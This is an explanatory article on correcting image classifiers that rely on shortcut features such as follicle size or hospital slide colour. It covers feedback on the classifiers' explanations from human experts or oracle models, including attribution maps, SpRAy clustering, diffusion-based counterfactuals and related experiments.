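# Correcting a classifier through feedback on its explanations, from people or from an oracle model

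## Why a classifier's reasons need correcting, and how the correction loop works

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs, such as images or documents, into classes. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn to sort from examples labelled by people. Nobody writes the rule a network learns, and it is hard to work out from the trained network. A network can therefore give right answers by relying on something irrelevant, such as the grass behind a cow. Correction through feedback on explanations is a way to find and repair such faults. An algorithm shows which features of the input a prediction depended on, a person or a second model judges whether those were the right ones, and that judgement is used to change the network. The aim is to change the network's decision strategy, meaning which features its output depends on and how it depends on them.

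### Follicles, size and shortcuts

A well-documented example comes from toxicology. To find out whether a chemical harms reproduction, laboratories count ovarian follicles (small sacs that each hold an egg cell) at different stages in the daughters of treated and untreated rats. The counting is slow and takes trained staff. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) examines a neural network meant to automate the counting.

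Experts tell the stages apart by the granulosa cells, which surround the egg. A primordial follicle, one that has not started to grow, has a single flattened layer of them. A growing follicle has at least one more layer, of cube-shaped cells. Growing follicles also tend to be bigger because of how they develop. *Stochastic nonlinear model for somatic cell population dynamics during ovarian follicle activation* (2019), a mathematical study of how follicles leave the primordial stage, describes the diameter increasing along with the number of cells, more in some follicles than in others. But size alone does not determine the class, since some large follicles still have only one layer.

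In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) published a set of 1,507 follicle images and counted the images with each combination of size and stage. The last column below, added here, shows what a rule based only on size would predict.

| Group | Images | Share of the data | Answer by size alone |
|---|---|---|---|
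| Small primordial | 776 | 51.5% | primordial (right) |
| Big growing | 459 | 30.5% | growing (right) |
| Big primordial | 155 | 10.3% | growing (wrong) |
| Small growing | 117 | 7.8% | primordial (wrong) |

The size rule ignores the granulosa cells, yet it is right on 776 + 459 = 1,235 of the 1,507 images, or 82%, compared with 62% for answering "primordial" every time. Size in this dataset is a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but does not define the class. Many papers call such a feature a "confounder" or "spurious feature". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses "shortcut" for the whole decision rule and "shortcut feature" for the feature it relies on.

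Each row of the table is a group, which consists of all examples that share one class and one value of the shortcut. An example's group label identifies its group. Average group accuracy is the unweighted mean of the accuracies on all the groups, so the 117 small growing follicles count as much as the 776 small primordial ones. For the size rule, it is (100 + 100 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 50%, no better than random guessing.

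A model that scores well on its own data because it relies on a shortcut is called a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that appeared to answer arithmetic questions but was responding to cues unrelated to arithmetic. In the follicle case, if a chemical changed the size of follicles without changing their stage, a classifier that relied on size would wrongly show a shift in the counts.

Real networks seldom follow a rule as simple as the size rule. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a standard image network on the follicle data. Its test accuracy was 84.5% overall, 72.5% averaged across groups and 48.1% on its worst group. A pure size rule would have scored zero on its worst group, so this network must also have learned something else, possibly the cell layers. The 2025 paper gives a lower average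 group accuracy, 65.9%, for its uncorrected follicle network, but the rarer groups are so small that a handful of images can move such figures by several points. A low score on one group also does not prove reliance on size, since small growing follicles may simply be harder to classify.

### Why held-out data do not expose the fault

Developers usually check a network on validation data, examples held back from training, and keep the version that scores best. If the validation images come from the same pool as the training images, they have the same mix of groups. In the follicle data, size gives the right answer on about 82% of the images. A network that gets all of those right and half of the exceptions has a validation accuracy of about 91%, which looks good, but its average group accuracy is 75%. The network that Delzer and Bender trained had similar scores, with 89.3% on the validation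 images and 79.2% averaged over groups.

With a stronger shortcut, the gap is much larger. Delzer and Bender also took tissue images from two hospitals, some healthy and some with breast cancer metastases, and selected them so that 98% of the healthy images came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous ones from the other. Slides from the two hospitals differ in colour. The network scored 99.0% on 200 validation images, and its two mistakes were the only two images in one of the four hospital-and-diagnosis groups. On a test set with groups of equal size, its accuracy was 55.3%.

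When a shortcut has no exceptions in the data, validation on similar data cannot detect it. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, in pictures where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than chance when the shapes could appear anywhere. It could have classified the original pictures by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test with the same layout can't show which rule the network learned. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that collecting more data of the same sort does not remove the problem, because large datasets have systematic biases too.

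Average group accuracy would expose the fault in the follicle and hospital cases, but only someone who had already done most of the diagnosis could compute it, because they would have to know what the shortcut is and record its value for every image. The follicle researchers did not start with that knowledge. Their network had high test accuracy, and maps of the pixels supporting its decisions did not show the expected attention to cell layers or make clear what it was using instead. They then trained a classifier on masked images of the follicles and generated altered images that changed its answer, which suggested that the shortcut was size.

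### The loop

The two main parties in the procedure are the student, which is the classifier being corrected, and the teacher, which judges the student's explanations. The teacher may be a human expert, an oracle model (a second classifier, assumed not to use the shortcut) or some other automated check.

1. The student predicts the class of an input.
2. An explainer, which is a separate algorithm, shows the basis of the prediction. It may produce an attribution map, which scores each pixel or word by its contribution, or a counterfactual, a minimally changed but realistic version of the input that flips the student's prediction.
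3. The teacher judges whether the prediction rests on the right evidence.
4. The verdict changes the student, for example through new training examples or an extra term in the training objective.

The rounds can continue until the student is good enough or the teacher's time runs out. With follicles, one round might start from a small primordial follicle that the student classifies correctly. The explainer returns the same follicle enlarged, and the student now answers "growing". The teacher looks at the granulosa cells, still finds one layer, and rejects the change as irrelevant to the class. The enlarged image can then be added to the training data with the label "primordial", which adds a member to a group that had only 155. The teacher needs to know what a primordial follicle is but doesn't need to have suspected size beforehand, and nobody has to supply group labels.

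A verdict on a classifier's explanation can separate two rules that agree on the answer, which an ordinary label can't do. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, describe this as a credit assignment problem, in which many features of an example could account for its label and the learning algorithm has to work out which of them do. For example, the label "growing" on a big growing follicle fits both the size rule and the cell-layer rule. Training adjusts a network according to the mismatch between its predictions and the labels, so a network that confidently gives the right answer is hardly adjusted, whichever rule it used.

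The labels already contradict the size rule on 272 follicles in the dataset. Some methods repair networks by giving more weight to such exceptions, usually with the help of group labels, but ordinary training often fails to use them to correct the shortcut. In seven of the nine datasets that Delzer and Bender used, the uncorrected network reached 100% accuracy on every group of training images, including the exceptions, but only 1.0% to 42.1% on the worst group of test images. It had memorised the exceptions and kept the shortcut for everything else. The follicle network's accuracy was only 49.4% on the worst group of training images, so it had not even memorised the exceptions.

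### Right and wrong, for right and wrong reasons

In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) named the loop "explanatory interactive learning" and divided the outcomes of each round into three cases. If the prediction is wrong, the teacher supplies the correct label and need not comment on the explanation. If the prediction and the explanation are both right, the teacher does nothing. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the teacher corrects the explanation, for instance by marking the words or image regions that the student should not have relied on.

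Under the size rule, 1,235 of the 1,507 follicle images (82%) fall into the last of these cases, a right prediction for the wrong reason. The other 272 get a wrong prediction, and none gets a right prediction for the right reason. A teacher who could only supply labels would find nothing to correct in the 1,235 images.

The scheme is slightly imprecise. Teso and Kersting treat the explanation of a wrong prediction as always wrong too, yet a network could attend to the right evidence, the granulosa cells, and still miscount the layers. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, keep the same rule but allow that the explanation of an error might carry some information about its cause. A sound explanation for one image also does not show that the student avoids the shortcut on others. Delzer and Bender note that some inputs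 do not contain the shortcut, so a student that relies on it elsewhere can still give sound explanations for those inputs.

Correcting the reasons behind a right answer can also lower measured accuracy. Schramowski and colleagues trained a network on five classes from PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs, and found that it recognised horses partly by a source tag in the bottom left corner of the picture. After feedback on where the tag was, the explanations no longer highlighted it, but test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. Some of the fall may come from losing a cue that also worked on the test photographs, and some may be damage from the correction itself. Overall accuracy cannot separate the two, for the same reason that it did not reveal the shortcut.

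### Where the procedure came from

The parts of the loop appeared separately. Zaidan and colleagues asked annotators of film reviews to highlight the phrases, called rationales, that justified a positive or negative verdict. They then trained the classifier to be less sure of its answer when a rationale was removed from the text. With the largest training set, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. The annotators gave the model richer labels but never saw its explanations, so the loop was incomplete. Three years later, *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) reported that machine-made rationales helped as much as human ones, a result its abstract calls unexpected. EluciDebug, a system for sorting email, added explanations from the model. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) singles it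 out as a proof of concept for the first framework to build explanations into interactive learning. EluciDebug showed users which words it relied on to separate work mail from personal mail, and let them adjust the weights directly. Users can correct a simple word-counting model this way, but not a network with millions of weights.

For neural networks, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed in 2017 to penalise the student during training whenever its explanation gave weight to regions that an annotator had marked as irrelevant. Teso and Kersting then introduced CAIPI, in which the teacher judges the student's current explanations in each round of training. CAIPI turns each correction into new training examples and works with any type of classifier. Schramowski and colleagues applied both approaches to plant research, where a biologist corrected a network that had been detecting leaf disease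 from the gel under the leaf.

The intended teacher in EluciDebug, CAIPI and the plant research was a human, although some experiments simulated one. Bender and colleagues (2023) explicitly included the option of an automated teacher. Their method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, explains the student through altered images, which an oracle model can label in place of a person, thousands of times if necessary. They proposed this for experiments and acknowledged that anyone with the data to train a trustworthy oracle should use those data to train the classifier itself.

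## Choosing the explanation the teacher will judge

A teacher can reject a shortcut only if the explanation shows its influence, and every type of explanation hides some shortcuts. In the follicle study, because the two explainers work differently, attribution maps suggested only that the network was not using the cell layers, while altered images suggested that it was using size.

### Attribution maps

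The teacher usually sees an attribution map as a heatmap over the input, with the strongest colours on the highest-scoring pixels or words.

Input gradients are the simplest way to get the scores. For each pixel, the explainer calculates the derivative of the class score with respect to the pixel's value, which is how fast the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. This measures the score's sensitivity to the pixel, not the pixel's contribution to the score. If a student's score is three times the brightness of one pixel, and that pixel is black (brightness 0), the gradient is 3 even though the pixel adds nothing to the score.

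Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which the follicle researchers used, divides the score itself among the pixels. As Delzer and Bender describe it, the calculation works back from the output one layer at a time. Each neuron passes its relevance to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron with a relevance of 3 received inputs of 4 and 2 from two neurons, those neurons get 2 and 1. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the network's output. Negative scores mark evidence against the class.

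LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, needs only the student's predictions. It makes many copies of the input with different parts hidden, such as patches of an image or words of a text, and records the student's prediction for each copy. It then fits a weighted sum that approximates these predictions from the parts that were visible. Each part's weight is its score.

All of these methods explain the student's predictions by highlighting regions of the input. This works well when the shortcut occupies a separate region, as the source tag does in the horse photographs.

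### Shortcuts that maps miss

It is hard to see what pattern of highlighted pixels could have indicated follicle size in the heatmaps that Bender and colleagues made in 2023, because the same pixels show both the follicle's cells and its extent.

However, the comparison with counterfactuals was not exact, because the two methods explained different networks. The heatmaps explained a YOLO network, which locates and classifies objects in an image. The counterfactuals explained a second network, which the researchers trained on images with everything outside a circle fitted to the follicle blacked out. The circle's width may have made size easier for that network to use. The case shows that counterfactuals can reveal a reliance on size, but not that the YOLO network also relied on it.

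Colour shifts cause a different difficulty because they affect every pixel. A map therefore marks the whole image, and a teacher can't tell the shift from everything else in the picture. Bender and colleagues, for example, trained classifiers to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, after tinting the pictures so that the tint correlated with hair colour. One version of the tint added up to 24 to each pixel's red value, on a scale from 0 to 255, and subtracted up to 12 from its green and blue values.

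A map also cannot mark a feature that is absent. Bender and colleagues (2025) list absent features, rescaling and colour profile among the things that attribution methods miss. This matters for follicles because a primordial follicle, unlike a growing one, has no second layer of cells. Even if the student used the right rule, its map would have no pixels to mark for the missing layer.

The opacity of a copyright tag is a less clear-cut case. In another version of the portraits from the 2023 paper, every picture has a tag in the corner whose opacity correlates with hair colour. A student that relies on opacity uses the corner of every picture, so the map may mark the corner whether the tag is faint or bold. The teacher then can't tell from the map whether the student associates faint or bold tags with blond hair.

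Heatmaps that Delzer and Bender published for a similar dataset weaken this argument. Their student classified faces as smiling or not smiling, and a bold watermark usually went with a smile. The maps gave bold watermarks positive scores for "smiling" and negative scores for "not smiling", and on some pictures they largely ignored the mouth. Even if a single map is ambiguous, a teacher could work out the role of opacity by comparing the signs of the scores across several pictures. However, Delzer and Bender knew where to look because they had added the watermark themselves.

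### Clusters of maps

Checking heatmaps one at a time is slow, and a shortcut that affects only some images is easy to miss. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, groups many heatmaps into clusters by similarity so that the teacher can judge a whole cluster at once.

1. An attribution method produces a map for every image.
2. The algorithm scores the similarity of each pair of maps. One common formula is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the maps and σ sets how quickly similarity falls off. Identical maps score 1 and very different ones score close to 0.
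3. It links each map to its nearest neighbours, which gives a network of similar maps.
4. It calculates eigenvectors of a matrix that describes this network, and uses them to give each map a short list of coordinates. Maps with strong links end up close together.
5. A clustering algorithm, or a person looking at a two-dimensional plot, picks out the groups.

Delzer and Bender illustrate the result with handwritten digits. Half of the zeros were red, and all the other digits were white. The maps for the zeros fell into two clusters, one for zeros the student recognised by colour and one for zeros it recognised by shape.

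SpRAy can also use relevance scores from deep inside the network, where colour and shape may activate different neurons even if they share the same pixels. In principle, this lets it detect shortcuts that look alike in ordinary heatmaps. This partly worked when Delzer and Bender used the clusters to label follicles as small or large. Between 63% and 97% of the labels in each group were correct.

They relied heavily on their own knowledge to get these results. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so they tried many settings and drew the boundaries by hand. They doubt that someone who did not already know the shortcut could have found the same groups. The choice of layer mattered most. For pictures with a simple difference in background brightness, a middle layer gave clearer clusters than a deep one. Maps that looked sensible to a person did not reliably give good clusters,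 and some poor-looking maps gave excellent ones.

SpRAy's clusters were worst for complex or gradual shortcuts. When the shortcut was watermark opacity, SpRAy assigned 30 pictures to the group of unsmiling faces with bold watermarks, but only six belonged there. For a blond-hair classifier whose shortcut was gender, Delzer and Bender found no usable clusters, and the maps often grouped by background colour instead. In one set of hospital images, the clusters formed around a black bar that covered part of a few pictures. The bar and the background colour may have been additional shortcuts, but there were no labels to check this. The poor clusters also make SpRAy less useful as a source of group labels.

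### How an explainer generates a counterfactual

A counterfactual shows the teacher a change to the image rather than a region of it. The teacher compares the original with the altered version and decides whether the class has really changed. If it has not, as with the enlarged primordial follicle, the teacher rejects the altered image as a false counterfactual, one that changed only a shortcut.

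The basic method moves the image towards the target class in small steps. At each step, the explainer calculates how changing each pixel would affect the student's probability for the target class. This is the same gradient that an input-gradient map displays. The explainer then shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the probability, and repeats the process until the student's answer changes.

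If the explainer flips the student's answer by changing the pixels directly, the result is usually useless to a teacher. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 values, and tiny changes to all of them can add up to a big change in the student's output. The original and changed images then look the same or differ by what seems to be random noise. Researchers call such a changed image an adversarial example. It shows that the student is fragile, but not which features the student relies on.

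Realistic images make up a very small part of all possible arrangements of pixels. To stay within that part, the explainer uses a generative model, a network that has learned to turn a code, z, into a realistic image, g(z). The explainer takes its gradient steps in the code rather than in the pixels. If ∇f is the gradient of the target probability with respect to the pixels, and J is the matrix of derivatives of the image with respect to its code, a small step in the code changes the image approximately in the direction J Jᵀ ∇f. Multiplying by J Jᵀ removes changes that the generator cannot make, which include most random noise. The remaining changes are of the kind that occur between real images, such as a larger follicle or an extra layer of cells.

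In 2023, Bender and colleagues used a generative model of this kind to alter images until the student's confidence in the new class reached 0.8, rather than stopping as soon as its answer changed. They wanted training examples that would move the student's decision boundary, the line between inputs it puts in different classes, and an example exactly on that line moves it very little. But if the search goes too far, the altered image loses its connection with the original. They chose 0.8 by trial as a compromise.

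Counterfactuals can also fail to reveal a shortcut. Bender and colleagues concede that when the shortcut was a shift in overall brightness, it was not obvious from some pairs what had changed. Each counterfactual shows only one way across the boundary, so it may reveal only one of a student's two shortcuts. To speed up the teacher's work, Bender and colleagues tried a version of SpRAy that plots the changes instead of the maps. Similar changes appear close together, and the expert draws a box around each cluster of invalid ones.

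### Smooth Counterfactual Explorer

In 2025, Bender and colleagues used Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE) as their explainer. Its generative model is a diffusion model, a network that has learned to remove noise from images and can therefore make a distorted image more realistic. Delzer and Bender describe three additions.

- **Smoothed gradients.** A student can have odd local errors even among realistic images, and a search that follows its gradients can get stuck in them. SCE trains a substitute network to imitate the student, with smoother gradients, and follows those.
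- **Sparsity.** SCE restricts each counterfactual to a change in one feature, so that the teacher does not have to judge several changes at once.
- **Diversity.** After producing one counterfactual, SCE locks the direction of change that it used. The next search from the same image has to find a different way to flip the answer.

Bender and colleagues tested how much the explainer matters by replacing SCE with three other diffusion-based explainers, ACE, DiME and FastDiME, while keeping the rest of their correction method the same. ACE noises and denoises the current image at every step, whereas DiME and FastDiME add noise once at the start and then use the student's gradients to guide the denoising.

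The test used three datasets of 1,000 images, each with a correlation of 0.96 between shortcut and class. In Square, the brightness of a small square defines the class and the brightness of the background is the shortcut. In Smiling, the shortcut is the opacity of a watermark on portraits. Camelyon is the set of tissue images from two hospitals. The table gives the average group accuracy after correction, in per cent.

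| Dataset | Uncorrected student | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 88.1 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | 51.4 | 79.4 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
| Camelyon | 55.3 | 55.3 | 48.4 | 50.8 | 78.7 |

ACE did as well as SCE on Smiling but made no difference on Square or Camelyon. The shortcut in Smiling is a small mark in the corner, while in Square and Camelyon it covers most of the picture. This fits one reason Bender and colleagues give, that other explainers tend to change features with few pixels. It can't be the whole explanation, because FastDiME did well on Square and poorly on Smiling. Bender and colleagues also mention searches that fail to converge and a lack of variety among the counterfactuals.

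On Camelyon, DiME and FastDiME left the student worse than before, so a weak explainer can do harm even when the rest of the procedure is the same. The table gives one figure for each combination and doesn't show how much results vary between runs. A lead of more than 20 points on Camelyon is unlikely to be chance, but a lead of 0.2 points on Smiling is too small to be meaningful. Some of the inventors of SCE ran the test. The figures measure accuracy after correction, not how easily a person could interpret the images.

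### Faster generators for foundation models

SCE is slow and does not work for every student. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) proposes an alternative, DiDAE, for classifiers that build on foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data and reused for many tasks. For example, CLIP turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, which a simple classifier can take as input.

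DiDAE edits the embedding directly, without gradient steps. It first finds a set of directions in the embedding space, ideally one for each concept, such as hair colour or gender. Suppose the student scores an embedding z as w·z, a weighted sum that is positive for one class and negative for the other. To produce a counterfactual along a direction v, DiDAE adds v multiplied by −2(w·z)/(w·v). The new score is w·z − 2(w·z) = −w·z, so the student's answer flips but the score keeps the same magnitude. A diffusion model then turns the edited embedding into an image. Each direction gives its own counterfactual, so the teacher can judge the concepts separately. If the student's score isn't a weighted sum of the embedding, DiDAE first fits a weighted sum that imitates the student.

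Bender and Morik measured about 64 counterfactuals a second for DiDAE on Square, and 0.02 for SCE on the same type of processor. Delzer and Bender made four counterfactuals for each of 1,000 images. At these speeds, making those 4,000 counterfactuals would take about a minute with DiDAE and more than two days with SCE.

DiDAE's images are less dependable than SCE's, however. Bender and Morik counted how many counterfactuals changed the predictions of both the student and a second network that they had trained from scratch to imitate it. Noise that exploits a quirk of one network is unlikely to change the other's prediction. For students that they trained from scratch, 36% of SCE's counterfactuals passed this test on Square and 92% on portraits with blond hair as the class, compared with 17.5% and 42% of DiDAE's. The two methods differed less in how well they corrected the student. On the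 portraits, SCE closed 23.4% of the gap between the student's average group accuracy and 100%, and DiDAE closed 20.4%.

The edit may fail when the student hardly depends on a concept, because w·v is then close to zero and the formula gives an enormous edit. Bender and Morik suspect that some edits move embeddings outside the range that the generator can draw properly. The Square test was also favorable to DiDAE, because the "foundation model" there was a network that they had trained to output the four properties that define each picture, including the shortcut.

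DiDAE has a clearer advantage for classifiers on top of CLIP. Bender and Morik could not use SCE for these, because its smoothing step requires a student that can be retrained from random weights. On the portraits, DiDAE closed 38.5% of the gap, against 31.5% for ACE, the best of the older explainers. Bender and Morik add that SCE rarely finds more than two counterfactuals per image because it masks regions it has already changed, so a shortcut that shares its pixels with the first feature can go undetected.

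### Explanations that oversell the student

Even accurate explanations can make a teacher overrate the student if they cover the wrong examples. In *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020) describe how this can happen when an algorithm chooses examples that the student is unsure about. If the student is confidently wrong about some type of input, the algorithm never chooses examples of that type. The teacher sees a series of reasonable predictions with reasonable explanations and concludes that the student is better than it is. Popordanoska and colleagues call this narrative bias.

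Their remedy, explanatory guided learning, replaces explanations of single predictions with a summary of the whole model. An algorithm fits a small decision tree to the student's predictions, balancing agreement with the student against simplicity, and turns the tree into rules. The summaries usually had between 5 and 30 rules. One rule from a hepatitis dataset predicts death for patients aged between 38.5 and 48.5 whose blood level of alkaline phosphatase is above 73. The teacher looks for a wrong rule and supplies an example that contradicts it, so the choice of examples no longer depends on the student's uncertainty.

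The summary may not show all of the student's mistakes, because the student may not follow the summary's rules on every input. Popordanoska and colleagues bound the error this can cause. Let ρ be the largest share of inputs on which any classifier of the student's type disagrees with its own summary. If the student's summary matches the correct classifier's summary, the student can still be wrong on up to 2ρ of inputs, because the student and the correct classifier can each differ from their summaries on up to ρ of inputs. If ρ is 10%, for example, the student could be wrong on up to 20% of inputs. More detailed rules reduce ρ but take longer to read.

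The experiments support the method in the situation it was designed for. On synthetic data with many small, scattered clusters of a rare class, its average F1 score (a measure of accuracy that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) was 0.70, compared with 0.55 and 0.52 for two methods that chose examples by the student's uncertainty. The examples those two methods chose overstated the student's performance, since it scored at least 0.30 higher on them than on test data.

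Overselling was much less common on real data. Each of the two uncertainty methods made the student look worse than it was on 12 of 15 real datasets. They made it look better than it was on all 15 only after the researchers flipped the labels of whole clusters and gave those examples 25 times the normal weight. The supervisor was a program that used the true labels to find bad rules, so how well people would find them is still unknown. The researchers also measured narrative bias through predictions, not through the explanations.

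A summary of this kind is also hard to write for images. A rule about follicle diameter would expose the shortcut at once, but only if someone had measured the diameter and included it as a feature.

A more basic objection is that explanations may not reveal a shortcut to someone who does not know what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*. They planted shortcuts in partly synthetic data so that they could verify which models relied on them. They then tested attribution maps, measures of a model's response to concepts the user chooses, and rankings of the training examples behind a prediction. None of these was effective for detecting an unknown shortcut, especially one that was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also sometimes pointed to a shortcut in models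 that did not use it.

Delzer and Bender often failed to find clusters with SpRAy even for shortcuts they had planted, which supports the objection for maps. Adebayo and colleagues did not test counterfactuals, which are easier for the teacher to judge because the only question is whether the class has changed. In the 2023 experiment with overall brightness, some changes were hard to see, yet correction still brought the student's accuracy on unbiased test images closer to the oracle model's. The teacher had to recognise blond hair rather than a shift in brightness. The follicle study is closer to the conditions Adebayo and colleagues set, because the researchers did not know about size in advance, but it is a single success with no control.

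False alarms are harder to rule out. If a counterfactual changes hair colour and eyebrows together, a teacher may conclude that the student used the eyebrows when it used only the hair. Sparse counterfactuals reduce this risk, but on Square almost two-thirds of SCE's images failed Bender and Morik's check with a second network. A teacher who took every visible change in such images as evidence of a shortcut would sometimes correct a fault the student did not have.

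## Collecting feedback from people, and how reliable it is

People can respond to an explanation in several ways, from clicking a button to writing out a rule. The form of the response determines what they need to know and which mistakes they are likely to make.

### Forms of feedback

In CAIPI, the teacher marks the parts that the explanation wrongly presents as important. Schramowski and colleagues consider this useful for scientists, who can often recognise a wrong reason without being sure of the right one. The typical error is omission, since the student can keep using anything the teacher doesn't mark, including shortcuts such as follicle size that have no region of their own.

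Marking the relevant parts, as Zaidan and colleagues' annotators did for film reviews, takes more knowledge because the teacher has to find all the evidence. A student that learns to use only the marked region may lose whatever the teacher left out. Even experts can't always find all the evidence. Schramowski and colleagues note that nobody can be sure what a valid explanation looks like for a leaf in the early stages of disease. They also found right and wrong reasons harder to define in text than in images.

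Bender and colleagues built a web page for judging counterfactuals. It shows an image beside its altered version, with buttons to accept or reject the change. In a field like toxicology, even this may take a trained expert. They describe the method as precise but slow, and in 2025 they called it impractical for experiments that need feedback on thousands of images. The verdict determines the altered image's training label, so errors directly affect the training data. If a tired teacher accepts an enlarged primordial follicle as "growing", the student gets a training example that supports the size rule.

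The SpRAy teacher reduces the work per image by having the expert draw boxes around clusters of invalid changes on a plot. The t-SNE algorithm makes the plot from the differences between the two images' codes in the generative model, and everything outside the boxes counts as accepted. Seeing many similar changes together can make the student's strategy easier to recognise, but because the expert judges a whole strategy at once, a single box can mislabel many images if the cluster mixes valid and invalid changes. Bender and colleagues warn that the clusters become less reliable when the student uses many different wrong strategies, or when the generator's codes do not keep different features separate.

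The teacher can also state a rule in words, such as "the background never matters", or edit rules that summarise the student. In some of the methods that Teso and colleagues review, the edited rules produce new training data, while in others they override the student's output without changing the student. A rule can cover thousands of inputs at once, but the teacher has to get its scope right. For example, "growing follicles are bigger" is true on average, but a student that learned it would have learned the shortcut.

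### What a correction is worth

Teso and colleagues claim that a few explanations are often as useful as many labels. Theoretical work shows how large this advantage can be when the teacher makes no mistakes.

*Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) studies a learner that gets a reason with each correction. Suppose the learner has to sort animals into classes such as mammals and fish. When shown a seahorse, it answers "mammal" and gives a horse as a similar animal it has seen before. The teacher replies that the seahorse is a fish and names "lives in water" as a feature that separates it from the horse. This feature only has to separate a cluster of animals that includes seahorses from a cluster that includes horses, not all fish from all mammals.

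The learner keeps a list of rules, each with a label and one or more conditions.

1. If a new animal meets all the conditions of a rule, the learner predicts that rule's label. If this is wrong, it adds a condition that excludes the new animal. The horse's rule would gain the condition "does not live in water".
2. If no rule fits, the learner predicts a default label. If this is wrong, it starts a new rule, with the feature the teacher named as its only condition.

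Suppose the animals form m clusters, each with a single label, and one feature is enough to separate any two clusters with different labels. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the learner then makes at most m² mistakes. Each mistake adds one condition to the list, so there are as many mistakes as conditions. There is at most one rule per cluster, because a rule always covers the whole cluster it started from. Each rule has at most m conditions, because it starts with one and each further condition permanently excludes another cluster.

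With 10 clusters, the learner makes at most 100 mistakes, however many features there are. This bound is fairly tight, because the worst case for m clusters is at least (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 mistakes, or 36 for 10 clusters. If the teacher uses only k different features, the limit is km, so with four features the learner would make at most 40 mistakes. In one run on a dataset of 101 animals with 21 features and seven classes, the learner made 14 mistakes before it settled on its final rules. By contrast, Dasgupta and colleagues note that learning two-class rules of a similar form from labels alone has proved computationally intractable.

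However, the teacher in this scheme comments only on wrong answers, so the learner never gets a correction if a shortcut gives the right answer on every example. The proof also assumes that the teacher is always right. The learner never removes a condition, so a wrong feature from the teacher can permanently exclude some animals from their own rule, and the learner may need an extra rule to cover them.

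*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, by Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), compares feedback with different amounts of detail. A learner searches for a hidden solution of L steps, with S options per step, by proposing one complete solution at a time. If the feedback is only "right" or "wrong", the learner may have to try every combination, so the number of attempts grows as S^L. If the teacher names the first wrong step, the learner can keep the steps before it and try another option for that step. This takes at most about S attempts per step, so the total grows as S × L. If the teacher also corrects the wrong step, the total grows only as L. With five steps and 10 options per step, the totals are 100,000, 50 and 5 attempts, ignoring constant factors.

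These figures assume that the learner can identify which possible solutions fit the feedback, and that the feedback is right on average. The formulas also do not apply directly to correcting a classifier, because an attribution map has no sequence of steps. But they show why it helps to locate a fault instead of only reporting that one exists.

Schramowski and colleagues used simulated feedback to compare training a classifier on labels alone with training it on labels and corrections. They added a small patch to a corner of each picture in a set of clothing images. The patch's shade depended on the class in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. With labels alone, the network scored 97% on the training pictures and 48% on the test pictures. The researchers then added one copy of every training picture with the patch's shade randomised, as if a teacher had marked the patch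 as irrelevant. Test accuracy rose to 82%, and to 85% with three copies. The simulated teacher found every patch without error, so the experiment does not show how few corrections would have been enough.

People can make fewer corrections if each one is copied to similar cases. *Explainable Human-in-the-Loop Segmentation via Critic Feedback Signals* (Shaeri, Woo and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks that assign a class to every pixel. If a person corrects a blue building that the network had labelled as sky, the system looks for regions with similar colours and textures in other images and makes the same correction there. Shaeri and colleagues report that this takes a third to a quarter of the annotation effort of standard retraining. If the network's mistake comes from relying on colour, however, the system may also relabel real sky as building because it matches the blue building.

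### The plant disease study

In the plant study by Schramowski and colleagues, the expert's feedback amounted to a single rule. The dataset has 2,410 images of discs cut from sugar beet leaves, 504 from healthy plants and 1,906 from plants inoculated with a leaf-spot fungus. Only about half of the inoculated samples had visible spots. Each disc lay on agar, a nutrient gel. The camera recorded wavelengths from 380 to 1,010 nanometres, well beyond visible light, and the researchers also made ordinary colour images from the recordings. They imaged each disc on five consecutive days and never split a disc's images between training and test data, so that a network could not score well by recognising individual leaves.

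The network for the full-spectrum images had 99% balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracies on the two classes), which the researchers found suspicious for such a difficult task. Its attribution maps highlighted the leaf in healthy samples but the gel in inoculated ones, even where the leaf had visible spots. Measurements showed that the gel reflected light differently in the two groups.

A plant biologist examined the predictions and maps and decided that the background was always a wrong reason. The researchers then made a mask for each image that marked everything outside the leaf as irrelevant, and retrained the networks with a penalty for relying on the marked area. They call the interaction simulated because one general verdict replaced repeated rounds of correction. The table shows balanced accuracy before and after retraining.

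| Test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Full spectrum, original background | 99% | 95% |
| Ordinary colour, original background | 89% | 87% |
| Full spectrum, background replaced by the average of non-leaf areas | 81% | 87% |
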